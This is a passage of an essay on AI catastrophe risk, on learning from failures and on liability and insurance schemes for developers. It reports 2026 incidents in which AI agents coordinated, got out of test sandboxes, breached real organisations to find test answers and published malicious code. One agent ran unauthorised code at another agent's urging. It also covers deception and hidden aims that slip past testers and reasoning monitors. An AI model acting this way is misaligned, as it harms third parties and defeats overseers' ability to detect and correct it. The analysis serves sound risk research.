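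AI laboratories make a related case for iterative deployment, releasing gradually stronger systems and learning from each one. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that society will adapt better to a gradual transition than to the sudden arrival of a very powerful system. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) adds that if AI improves continuously, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Laboratories also earn money from each release, which gives them another reason to favor this policy. Altman acknowledged that continuing to deploy systems this way might one day become too dangerous.

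In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who was also working at OpenAI, writes that he thinks detecting dangerous behaviour matters more than preventing it. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon can keep asking a chatbot for help until it fails to refuse once. If the company also looks for suspicious requests, each attempt risks detection. With a 5 percent chance of detection per request, that person would have only an 8 percent chance of making 50 requests unnoticed.

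That calculation treats each request as a separate chance to catch the attacker. A monitor with a blind spot might miss all 50.

Barak also argues that humanity could survive a superintelligence with harmful aims. He compares it to North Korea, which might have ruled the world with its nuclear weapons 200 years ago but is poor and isolated today because other countries are stronger. A hostile AI would likewise face other AI systems working for people. They could probably contain it if they had a large enough advantage, especially since very large attacks are disproportionately hard to carry out.

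Barak accepts that humanity would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy us. His argument also depends on the defending systems being reliable. If they came from the same model as the attacker, or learned the same harmful behavior in training, they might fail at the same time.

### The case that one failure could be final

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that people can't manage such risks by trial and error. Humanity learned to cope with poisonous food, dangerous animals and car accidents because some people survived each mistake and could warn others. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody able to give that warning.

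In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI divide AI development into the time before a system is strong enough to kill everyone and the time after. Engineers can make mistakes before that point and correct them. But they will have tested their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and those methods must work the first time on a system that could. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the probe thoroughly on the ground, but conditions in space are different, and no one can go up to repair it.

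This argument allows for any number of smaller failures before an irreversible one. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that fixing those failures would show how a much more capable system will behave. A model may behave well only because it is too weak to deceive its testers. Its good record would then be weak evidence that a successor able to deceive them would also behave well.

Barak expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, so he thinks most lessons will carry over. He also doubts there will be a single moment when AI becomes dangerous. If he is right, people should see partial failures first, such as a system that tries to take control of a company's computers and fails. But a system that could judge its own chances well might not try until it was likely to succeed.

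The former ExxonMobil engineer who wrote for MIRI about missing risk estimates distinguishes between evident and hidden failures. Engineers call a failure evident if they would notice it in normal operation, like a flat tyre on a moving car. A flat spare tyre is a hidden failure, because the driver may discover it only when the spare is needed. Evident failures usually get fixed, unless they are utterly catastrophic.

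AI training may turn visible failures into hidden ones. If testers catch a model deceiving them and then train it to pass the test, it would appear to improve whether it had become more honest or had become better at recognising the test and hiding what it does.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. However, training a model to produce more acceptable reasoning could teach it to hide its actual reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company accidentally trained models this way in some runs and has since added technical measures to make a repeat less likely.

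### What if no single failure is decisive?

Both sides tend to picture the catastrophe as one event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive kind, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence. She contrasts it with an accumulative kind, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken society until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

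Suppose AI does six units of damage to a country's institutions each year, and people repair five. If the institutions collapse after losing a net 40 units, they will last 40 years. AI will do the same amount of damage in the final year as in the first, so someone who monitored only yearly damage would see no reason for alarm.

An accumulative catastrophe, in which smaller harms add up to a collapse, would give plenty of warnings, but each would look like an ordinary misfortune. Tolerating small failures is therefore risky, because each loss could be acceptable while the total was not. Focusing on the first superintelligence could also miss the danger, since a society could prevent a takeover and still decline through accumulated damage. Nobody knows where the breaking point is, or whether there is one, and societies adapt and become better at making repairs. Kasirzadeh's distinction between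 decisive and accumulative risks is a reason to track the damage that remains after repairs, as well as yearly losses, but it doesn't show that a collapse is likely.

### What happened in 2026?

In 2026, AI agents from two leading developers broke into other organisations' computers without anyone intending it. The best-documented case began with tests of how well OpenAI's models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were meant to work separately exchanged messages and gained access to the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the tests.

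The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data, and copied some private test material to a public page. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but kept going because they wrongly expected the test to check how they had found it.

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack itself and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Four days later, OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack. It isolated the main model involved, delayed some training, and began requiring automated monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

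OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations while trying to attack fictional ones. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave them access.

One model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it. A third broke into a company's web application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic began working with the victims it could reach to repair the damage. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that the first model had also deleted records from the database, and disclosed a fourth incident that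 its first search had missed.

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests and later resumed them with a monitor that blocks attempts to leave the test environment and alerts a person. Outside testers must now check that the environment is sealed and tell the model explicitly what it may not do.

OpenAI's agents also entered a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to June 19, Australian time. OpenAI had noted it by August 12 but didn't tell the Australian government until September 10.

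OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions about the delay at a parliamentary inquiry in October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he called the company's response "not good enough". He said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts, and that it had learned to inform victims even when its information was incomplete.

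| Breach | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | How the victims found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 10–13 | July 20 | Hugging Face detected it by July 16 |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April or later | July 24 | Anthropic began telling them on July 27 |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | Anthropic told them |
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | OpenAI told the government on September 10 |

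None of these breaches caused a catastrophe. The damage was only partly reversible, because the organisations could close the gaps in their security but couldn't make copied data secret again.

More cases have emerged since. On October 15, India's computer emergency response team announced that AI agents had gained access to business records, including personal data, at several Indian organisations. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that none of the victims had detected the access. An unnamed official told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the damage was limited because the developers had reported the incidents in time (*IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*). By the time of the Australian inquiry, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents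 involving its agents.

### Did the developers learn from the warnings?

People who expect correctable failures can point to how quickly one company learned from another's failure. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and stopped its tests the same day. Newer models also seem to behave better. When Anthropic simulated the conditions of one incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the malicious package, took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

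Developers can also learn from experiments before an accident happens. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to a greater degree than Anthropic's ordinary models did. The experiment suggests that rewarding cheating in training is one cause of this behavior, and developers can work on it without putting a real company at risk.

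Barak's case for detection also has some support. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the tests in which the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

People who fear a decisive failure can reply that OpenAI misunderstood the warnings it had. One team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't realise how serious this was. They repaired the system and restarted the tests, and by July 8 the agents were exchanging messages and using the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

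Others can't learn from failures they don't hear about. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed an earlier, similar incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki, until Reuters wrote about it. Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Fortune (2026) later reported that outside researchers had then found traces of the agents on other sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Kwon accepted that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't reported it. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught its breaches.

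It can be hard to know what went wrong even after an investigation. Anthropic first described its incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and had pursued their task recklessly. It couldn't find a single root cause. Its pre-release checks had not revealed how severe the problem was. One of its newer monitors would still have missed the malicious package, because it relied on the model's written reasoning and classified the attack as simulated.

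The message exchanges at OpenAI also give mixed evidence about whether well-behaved AI systems would restrain others. Some agents refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data. But one agent that had doubts about running unauthorised code ran it after another agent told it to, and the refusals didn't prevent the breach.

The incidents are good evidence that serious failures can come before a catastrophe, but weaker evidence that developers will respond well enough. Suppose a company has a 40 percent chance of noticing any one warning and fixing its cause. If the outcomes are independent, five warnings give it a 92 percent chance of doing so at least once. If it misses warnings for the same reason each time, such as pressure to finish a model or a monitor that can't detect that kind of failure, the chance could stay close to 40 percent.

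It was also fortunate that the agents were mostly trying to pass tests. Anthropic found no sign that its models had pursued goals beyond their task or tried to hide what they had done. That is reassuring about those models, but it also means investigators have been learning from failures that left a clear record, and they may find it harder to recognise failures that don't leave one.

### Why can a low loss rate hide a large risk?

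Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found the same four incidents, involving seven runs, and nothing else as severe. That is a rate of about one in 69 million, which would be excellent for a payments network. But when Anthropic recreated one of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time.

These figures are compatible because most of the 481 million records involved other tasks. The overall rate depends mainly on how often a model meets the conditions that lead it to misbehave. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 test tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed during the Hugging Face breach. A company that gave its agents more impossible tasks could see many more failures without any change in the model.

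A clean record from many copies of a model is also weaker evidence of safety than one from the same number of separate people. A million customers may use one model for a year without trouble, but if it has a fault that appears only in rare conditions, every copy has that fault. The Indian authorities saw something similar when agents in separate operations found and reused the same exposed password or key. Such shared faults could also send insurers thousands of claims at once.

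Like insurers' claims data, such a record also goes out of date when a new version can do things its predecessor could not. Years of safe customer service by chatbots would be weak evidence about the safety of an agent that can find unknown flaws in software.

The record is least useful if a model has hidden aims and misbehaves only when it expects to succeed. Suppose people think there is a 5 percent chance that a model is like this, and assume that a safe model would pass every test. The table shows how much passing tests should lower their estimate.

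| Tests passed | Chance of hidden aims, if such a model slips once in 10,000 tests | Chance of hidden aims, if such a model never slips in a test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1.9% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.0002% | 5% |

Testing soon becomes very informative if a model with hidden aims sometimes mistakes a test for a real opportunity, but it achieves nothing if the model can always tell them apart. Current models are probably somewhere in between, and nobody has shown that the models in the 2026 incidents had hidden aims. Anthropic's simulations show how hard the question is to settle, because its newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for real systems.

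Fraudsters also hide their intentions and adapt to new defences. But there are many of them, and they mostly work separately. They usually steal to make a living, so they keep revealing their methods. When one finds a weakness, a bank often has time to respond before others copy it.

Some fraudsters wait for a better opportunity. In bust-out fraud, a borrower repays on time for months to obtain a higher credit limit, then spends all of it and disappears. The bank can absorb the loss because the credit limit caps it and most other borrowers intend to repay. The bank could not rely on either protection if one AI model handled all its accounts and could move money without a limit.

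## Can law or the state insure an AI catastrophe?

Insurance repays people after a loss and makes whoever takes a risk pay for it beforehand. Nobody could repay the victims of an AI failure that also destroyed the insurers and the courts. But a developer that had to pay $1 billion for creating a small chance of such a failure would still have a reason to reduce that chance. A law or government programme might therefore be able to charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe whose victims it could never compensate.

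### Why isn't the threat of a lawsuit enough?

Tort law lets injured people sue for compensation and also tries to prevent harm. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes should take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. But a company can't pay more than it has, so damages beyond that amount don't deter it. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it may owe.

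Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. The developer can lose only the $100 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year, or 1 percent of the expected harm. A precaution that cost $1 billion a year and halved the risk would save society an average of $5 billion a year but save the developer only $50 million a year, so the developer would have no financial reason to take it.

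American law also makes it hard for victims to recover damages, even when the developer could afford to pay them. Victims usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares this to a car accident case, where the court considers whether the driver was drunk or speeding but not whether the trip was worth the danger. If a developer ran all the usual tests and a criminal still got around its safeguards, the victims would probably lose.

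Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants courts to hold developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable. They would then pay for the harm they caused however careful they had been, as people do when they use dynamite or keep a tiger. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that the usual case for strict liability neglects its effect on insurance. Strict liability also doesn't give developers any more money to pay damages, although it makes lawsuits against them easier to win.

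### Can courts charge for near misses?

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, through lawsuits over accidents small enough to compensate. If such an accident could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, to reflect the catastrophe the developer had risked.

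Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, can't find enough volunteers, and deceives people into taking a dangerous drug. The injured patients could sue, and the company could afford to pay them. But the deception would show that the system was acting against its makers' wishes. A shrewder system might have behaved well until it could do far more damage.

Suppose training and releasing a system creates a one-in-a-million chance of a $1,000 trillion loss. The expected cost is $1 billion. If there is also a 1 in 10 chance of an accident that reveals the same flaw and that the developer can pay for, the court would have to add $10 billion to the damages for that accident, because a 1 in 10 chance of paying $10 billion costs $1 billion on average. If the chance of that accident is only 1 in 1,000, the court would have to add $1 trillion, which the developer couldn't pay.

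The table shows what happens if the developer can pay at most $10 billion in punitive damages.

| Chance of a payable accident | Accidents for each catastrophe | Punitive damages needed | What the developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | $100 billion | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $1 trillion | $10 million |

If a catastrophe would cost L and has probability q, and a warning accident that the developer can pay for has probability p, punitive damages for the accident must be qL/p. A developer that can pay only A will therefore bear the full expected cost only if warning accidents are at least L/A times as likely as catastrophes. Weil accepts this limit. He calculates that punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe,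 but only ten times if there are ten. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) adds that the remedy fails for dangers that are unlikely to give any warning.

The result also depends on how the court values lives. A loss of $1,000 trillion is about $125,000 for each person alive. American agencies value preventing a death at $10 million. At that value, extinction would cost $80,000 trillion, and even the accident with a 1 in 10 chance would require $800 billion in punitive damages.

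### How would a court divide the damages?

One system might injure many people in different ways. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each victim's share, S:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

- N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, $1 billion in the example.
- C_P is the harm this victim suffered.
- C_T is the total payable harm that the system was expected to cause.
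- E_P measures how closely this kind of injury is linked to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the chance of catastrophe, it is 1. If they cut that chance by only 10 percent, it is 0.2.
- E_A is the average of this measure across all the payable injuries.

If the accident with a 1 in 10 chance does $50 million of harm to one victim, the expected payable harm is $5 million. The formula gives $1 billion × 50/5, or $10 billion, as before. But Weil also suggests that a court could estimate C_T from the harm the system actually did. Here that would be $50 million, which would reduce the award to $1 billion. Before releasing the system, the developer would expect to pay only $100 million for a risk that costs $1 billion, because nine times out of ten there would be no accident. So courts would have to use the expected harm, which is harder to estimate.

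The last two terms of the formula are meant to discourage developers from trying to eliminate the embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and says the formula should give heavy weight to how closely each injury is linked to the catastrophe.

The formula also discourages cheating in another way, but only while the developer can pay the full award. If the developer halves the chance of an accident and leaves the catastrophe as likely as before, the award doubles and the expected payment stays the same. But once the award exceeds what the developer has, making accidents rarer saves it money. In the table, a developer that reduced the chance of an accident from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 would save $990 million on average, even if the chance of catastrophe hadn't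 changed. It could do that by training a system to hide its faults.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* raises further objections. Courts would have to estimate N with little evidence, and different juries might reach very different figures. Developers might respond by hiring better lawyers instead of making their systems safer. Large punitive awards could also violate the constitutional right to due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be lawful. The $10 billion award in the example is 200 times the victim's loss.

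### The Price-Anderson scheme for nuclear accidents

The United States has already tried to insure a technology whose worst accident could bankrupt its owner. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when companies were reluctant to build reactors without protection from huge claims and insurers wouldn't sell enough cover. The scheme now has three layers:

1. The operator of a large reactor site buys about $500 million of private liability insurance, which pays first.
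2. If the claims are higher, every operator contributes, whichever plant had the accident. Each owes up to about $158 million per reactor, in instalments of at most about $25 million a year. With some 95 reactors, this raises about $15 billion.
3. Above a total of roughly $16 billion, the operators owe nothing more. Congress has promised to look for further ways to compensate the victims, but it hasn't guaranteed them any particular sum.

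The federal government originally provided the second layer and charged operators for it. The fee depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so it gave operators little reason to run their plants more safely. The shared layer that replaced the government's coverage gives operators a reason to care about one another's safety, since each has to pay for the others' accidents.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, suggests a similar arrangement for AI, in which every leading developer would owe a share of the losses from a catastrophe that any one of them causes. To match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, five developers would owe $3 billion each, which the largest could probably pay. For a $1 trillion loss, they would owe $200 billion each. A disaster that size would probably also wipe out much of the value of their stock, whereas reactor operators can keep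 selling electricity while they pay for an accident at another operator's plant.

Weil opposes copying the nuclear liability cap for AI. He thinks a cap makes sense if the goal is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent a catastrophe. He also argues that regulators know how to make reactors safe, while nobody can yet write equivalent rules for AI.

### Trout's two proposals

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, draws on the nuclear scheme to propose rules for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable, so victims wouldn't need to prove fault. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims would claim from the developer and not from the many businesses using its model. It would be capped, and developers would have to buy insurance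 for it.

Compulsory insurance would help with a problem called the winner's curse. If five developers make honest but uncertain estimates of a system's danger, the one with the lowest estimate is most likely to go ahead, so the company that builds the system will tend to have underestimated the risk. An insurer with its own money at stake would have a reason to check the estimate.

The limit on liability does little harm if it is set near what the developer and its insurer could pay, because a larger award would go unpaid anyway. A lower limit would weaken the developer's incentive to take care. If the law limited the liability of a developer worth $100 billion to $20 billion, the developer would ignore $80 billion of harm that it could have paid for.

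In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the government insure developers directly against disasters. Anyone who wanted to train a model above a certain size would have to join the programme and pay a fee for each training run. Officials would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, surveyed regularly, would estimate how likely they were.

The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards people for honest answers when nobody can check the facts. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Experts score higher if their answer is more common than the group predicted. Suppose experts predict that 20 percent of them will put a disaster's chance above 1 in 1,000, but 30 percent do. Those who said "above" score ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, and those who said "below" score ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13.

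Respondents do best by answering honestly if most others do too. A person who holds an opinion has some evidence that others share it, and so should expect people in general to underestimate how common it is. Developers would still be tempted to report low risks to reduce their fees. Trout would leave out a developer's own answers when setting its fee, include many independent experts, and fine anyone who colluded.

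However, the method rewards experts for giving honest estimates, which can still all be wrong. The estimates of existential risk mentioned earlier ranged from 0.12 to 20 percent, so the choice of experts could change the fee more than a hundredfold.

Trout would spend the fees on safety research, using a formula that gives more money to projects with wide support. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16 million, $12 million of it from the government. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing.

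Once the government had spent the fees this way, it would have no fund for victims and would have to pay them from other taxes or by borrowing. The fee would still put a price on the risk. Trout also describes it as a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they cause others. He notes that governments are themselves judgment-proof against existential risks.

### Could investors carry the risk?

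AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds like those already sold for cyber risks. A separate legal entity would hold the investors' money in safe assets and release some or all of it to pay claims after a specified AI disaster. In return, the developer would pay the investors interest each year.

The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2 percent a year. Investors would want a further four to six times that amount for taking on an unfamiliar risk, so a developer would pay $10 million to $14 million a year for $100 million of cover. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could buy $350 million to $500 million of cover in total. AI Frontiers estimates that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. The upper figure is a tenth of the $50 billion at which losses become too large for private insurers.

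The bond has to define a disaster precisely. If payment depends on a court ruling, victims may wait years. A measurable trigger, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of computing power, would work faster but might pay out when little harm had been done, or fail to pay after a real disaster. A trigger based on losses across the whole industry would avoid arguments about which company was to blame, but would give each company less reason to be careful.

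Investors have little reason to charge for the risk of extinction, since an investor who died in the catastrophe would be no worse off for having bought the bond. The price could reflect that risk only indirectly. AI Frontiers also proposes tying each developer's interest rate to an independent index of its safety practices. Developers might then earn a lower rate by taking precautions that reduce the risk of both extinction and disasters that would trigger a payout.

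### Foom liability and apocalypse insurance

The economist Robin Hanson proposed "foom liability" in 2023. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself until it is far more powerful than anyone expected. Like Weil, Hanson would increase the damages for smaller accidents, but he would use a checklist instead of an estimate of the catastrophe's probability:

D = (M + H) × F^N

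D is the amount the developer owes, H is the harm to the victims, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, deliberate deception and an AI system resisting its owners' control. Lawmakers would choose M and F. If M is $1 million and F is 2, a developer whose AI caused $10 million of harm would owe $11 million if none of the signs contributed, $176 million if four did and $2.8 billion if all eight did.

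A court could count warning signs more easily than estimate a one-in-a-million risk. But the result depends heavily on F, and the formula doesn't ensure that the result matches the danger. With F at 3, the same accident with all eight signs would cost $72 billion.

Nate Soares of MIRI, also in 2023, argued that developers should have to buy "apocalypse insurance", with premiums high enough to make reckless development unaffordable. Since nobody could claim after an apocalypse, people would have to receive any compensation in advance. If each life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would cost $10 per person, or $80 billion in all. A 1 percent chance would cost $800 trillion, about seven times what the world produces in a year, so requiring the insurance would amount to a ban.

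| Scheme | Who pays? | When? | What if nobody is left to collect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer | After a smaller accident | It works only if a smaller accident came first |
| Price-Anderson | The operator's insurer, then all operators | Premiums beforehand, the rest afterwards | Nobody pays beyond the premiums |
| Limited liability with compulsory cover | The developer, then its insurer | Premiums beforehand, claims afterwards | The insurer pays nothing, so it had little reason to charge for the risk |
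| Government indemnity | The developer, then taxpayers | Fees beforehand, claims afterwards | The developer has already paid for the risk |
| Catastrophe bonds | The developer, then investors | Interest beforehand, claims afterwards | Nobody releases the money |
| Foom liability | The developer or its insurer | After a smaller accident | It works only if a smaller accident came first |
| Apocalypse insurance | The developer | Beforehand | The developer has already paid for the risk |

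Charging in advance is the only method here that doesn't require a smaller accident to occur or someone to survive to pay, but it depends entirely on an estimate of the risk.

### Would insurers make developers safer?

Compulsory cover could still prevent some catastrophes if insurers insisted on better safety. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that they would. Their paper *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) describes a 2012 meeting where the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped insurers would use their claims records to find the best defences, then offer discounts to companies that adopted them.

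The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to improve security. Insurers relied on questionnaires that could establish whether a company used encryption but not whether it did so properly. Most based prices on a company's revenue and industry, so companies got no discount for better security. The lawyers insurers supplied after a breach sometimes discouraged people from recording what had gone wrong, because victims might use the record in court. Insurers therefore lost some of the evidence they needed to learn which defences worked.

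Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do much the same, and want governments to require incident reports, tests and audits directly. CSIS similarly notes that cyber insurance matured without developing a way to verify customers' security.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic requirements, such as two-factor authentication. He argues that even crude pricing can help, because a company that uses AI more will pay more. But such pricing rewards developers for doing less without rewarding them for doing the same work more safely.

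Trout's other examples are more encouraging. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Most of those accidents happened often enough for insurers to learn which precautions worked. A nuclear accident is a closer comparison to an AI catastrophe. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report had put it at once in 20,000. Trout says the insurers were roughly right.

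Across a hundred reactors, the insurers' figure implies a serious incident every four years and the government's implies one every 200 years, so experience could soon show which was closer. Experience wouldn't provide a similar test of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Trout also credits insurers with helping to cut serious incidents at American plants more than tenfold, but government inspectors also worked at those plants, and the drop alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

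Weil thinks insurers would at least judge developers more honestly than paid auditors do. Several recent proposals would let developers choose and pay the organisations that certify them, and he compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business by being lenient. An insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the claims. He concedes that this advantage disappears for the rarest catastrophes, because they would bankrupt the insurer. For the $100 billion developer described earlier, $50 billion of compulsory cover would raise the expected payment from $100 million to $150 million a year, still far below the expected harm of $10 billion.

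Weil replies that the same precautions often reduce both insurable and uninsurable harm. He cites the Hugging Face breach, which involved weakened safeguards and failed containment, because the same failures could lead to a much worse disaster. His argument is plausible for a system that escapes because someone set up a test badly, but less so for one that behaves well until it can't be stopped, because an insurer would see nothing to charge for.

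Trout, who wants insurers to focus on catastrophes, argued in 2025 that a broad requirement to insure routine AI risks would do less good than a narrow one covering a few major developers. He would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through insurers they own individually. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist favour a mutual, an insurer that its customers own together. Its members would enforce safety standards, review one another's accidents and share the cost of safety research.

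A handful of developers make a poor insurance pool, and Trout accepts that pooling isn't very effective for such risks. He relies instead on the members' reluctance to pay for one another's mistakes. That reluctance should work against a single careless developer, but less well against a danger they all prefer to overlook, such as one whose remedy would slow the whole industry.

Three of the people in this dispute, Trout, Kvist and Dattani, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. Kvist co-founded it. Trout says he finished the research behind his 2026 essay before joining the company, which did not fund it. Weil, Schwarcz and Wolff are academics, though Weil also contributed to the report on insuring AI agents that Trout led.

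Both camps, Trout on one side and Schwarcz and Wolff on the other, want developers to disclose more about their risks, and neither thinks insurance can replace regulation. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that owes nothing for the harm it causes has little need to insure against it. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect cover for AI liability to grow much as cyber insurance did, and think worries about insurability are exaggerated or unwarranted. They may be right about most AI lawsuits, but that wouldn't settle who would pay for a catastrophe.

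### What does the law require in late 2026?

California's SB 53 makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that it limits financial penalties to $1 million, even for incidents as deadly or costly as the catastrophes it defines. The limit applies to each violation of the law's own rules, such as failing to report an incident, and it doesn't stop victims from suing for compensation. But $1 million is too little to influence a company worth hundreds of billions. In 2024, the governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which relied more on liability.

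Illinois's 2026 law also requires audits. An audit may find a danger that a developer has missed or hidden, but it doesn't create a fund for victims or make the auditor pay for a catastrophe.

Connecticut passed a law in the spring of 2026 allowing the state to approve up to five private organisations to certify AI companies. Weil reports that a certificate would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability. He describes California's SB 813 as shielding certified developers from tort claims. Weil wrote in July that the bill had failed, but Gizmodo reported in September that it had become law, so its status is unclear. Such a shield would weaken the incentive that most of the schemes above try to strengthen.

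The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. Weil says the bill would need an amendment to link those audits to insurance. Anthropic has drafted a separate bill, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. It would let the government stop a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage, if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. This power could help prevent a catastrophe but would not pay for the losses from one.

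Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* says the competing proposals in Congress are unlikely to advance soon. It also says that liability for advanced AI is unresolved, and that some people in both government and industry oppose shielding developers from it.

European lawmakers proposed an AI Liability Directive but never adopted it. They did revise the EU's general rules on defective products, partly to help people who can't prove what went wrong inside an AI system. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that national rules will not work well for harm that crosses borders. A court in one country may order a foreign developer to pay, but victims may have trouble collecting if the developer has few assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments, and warns that developers might otherwise move to places with weaker rules.

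### Does a government backstop subsidise the danger?

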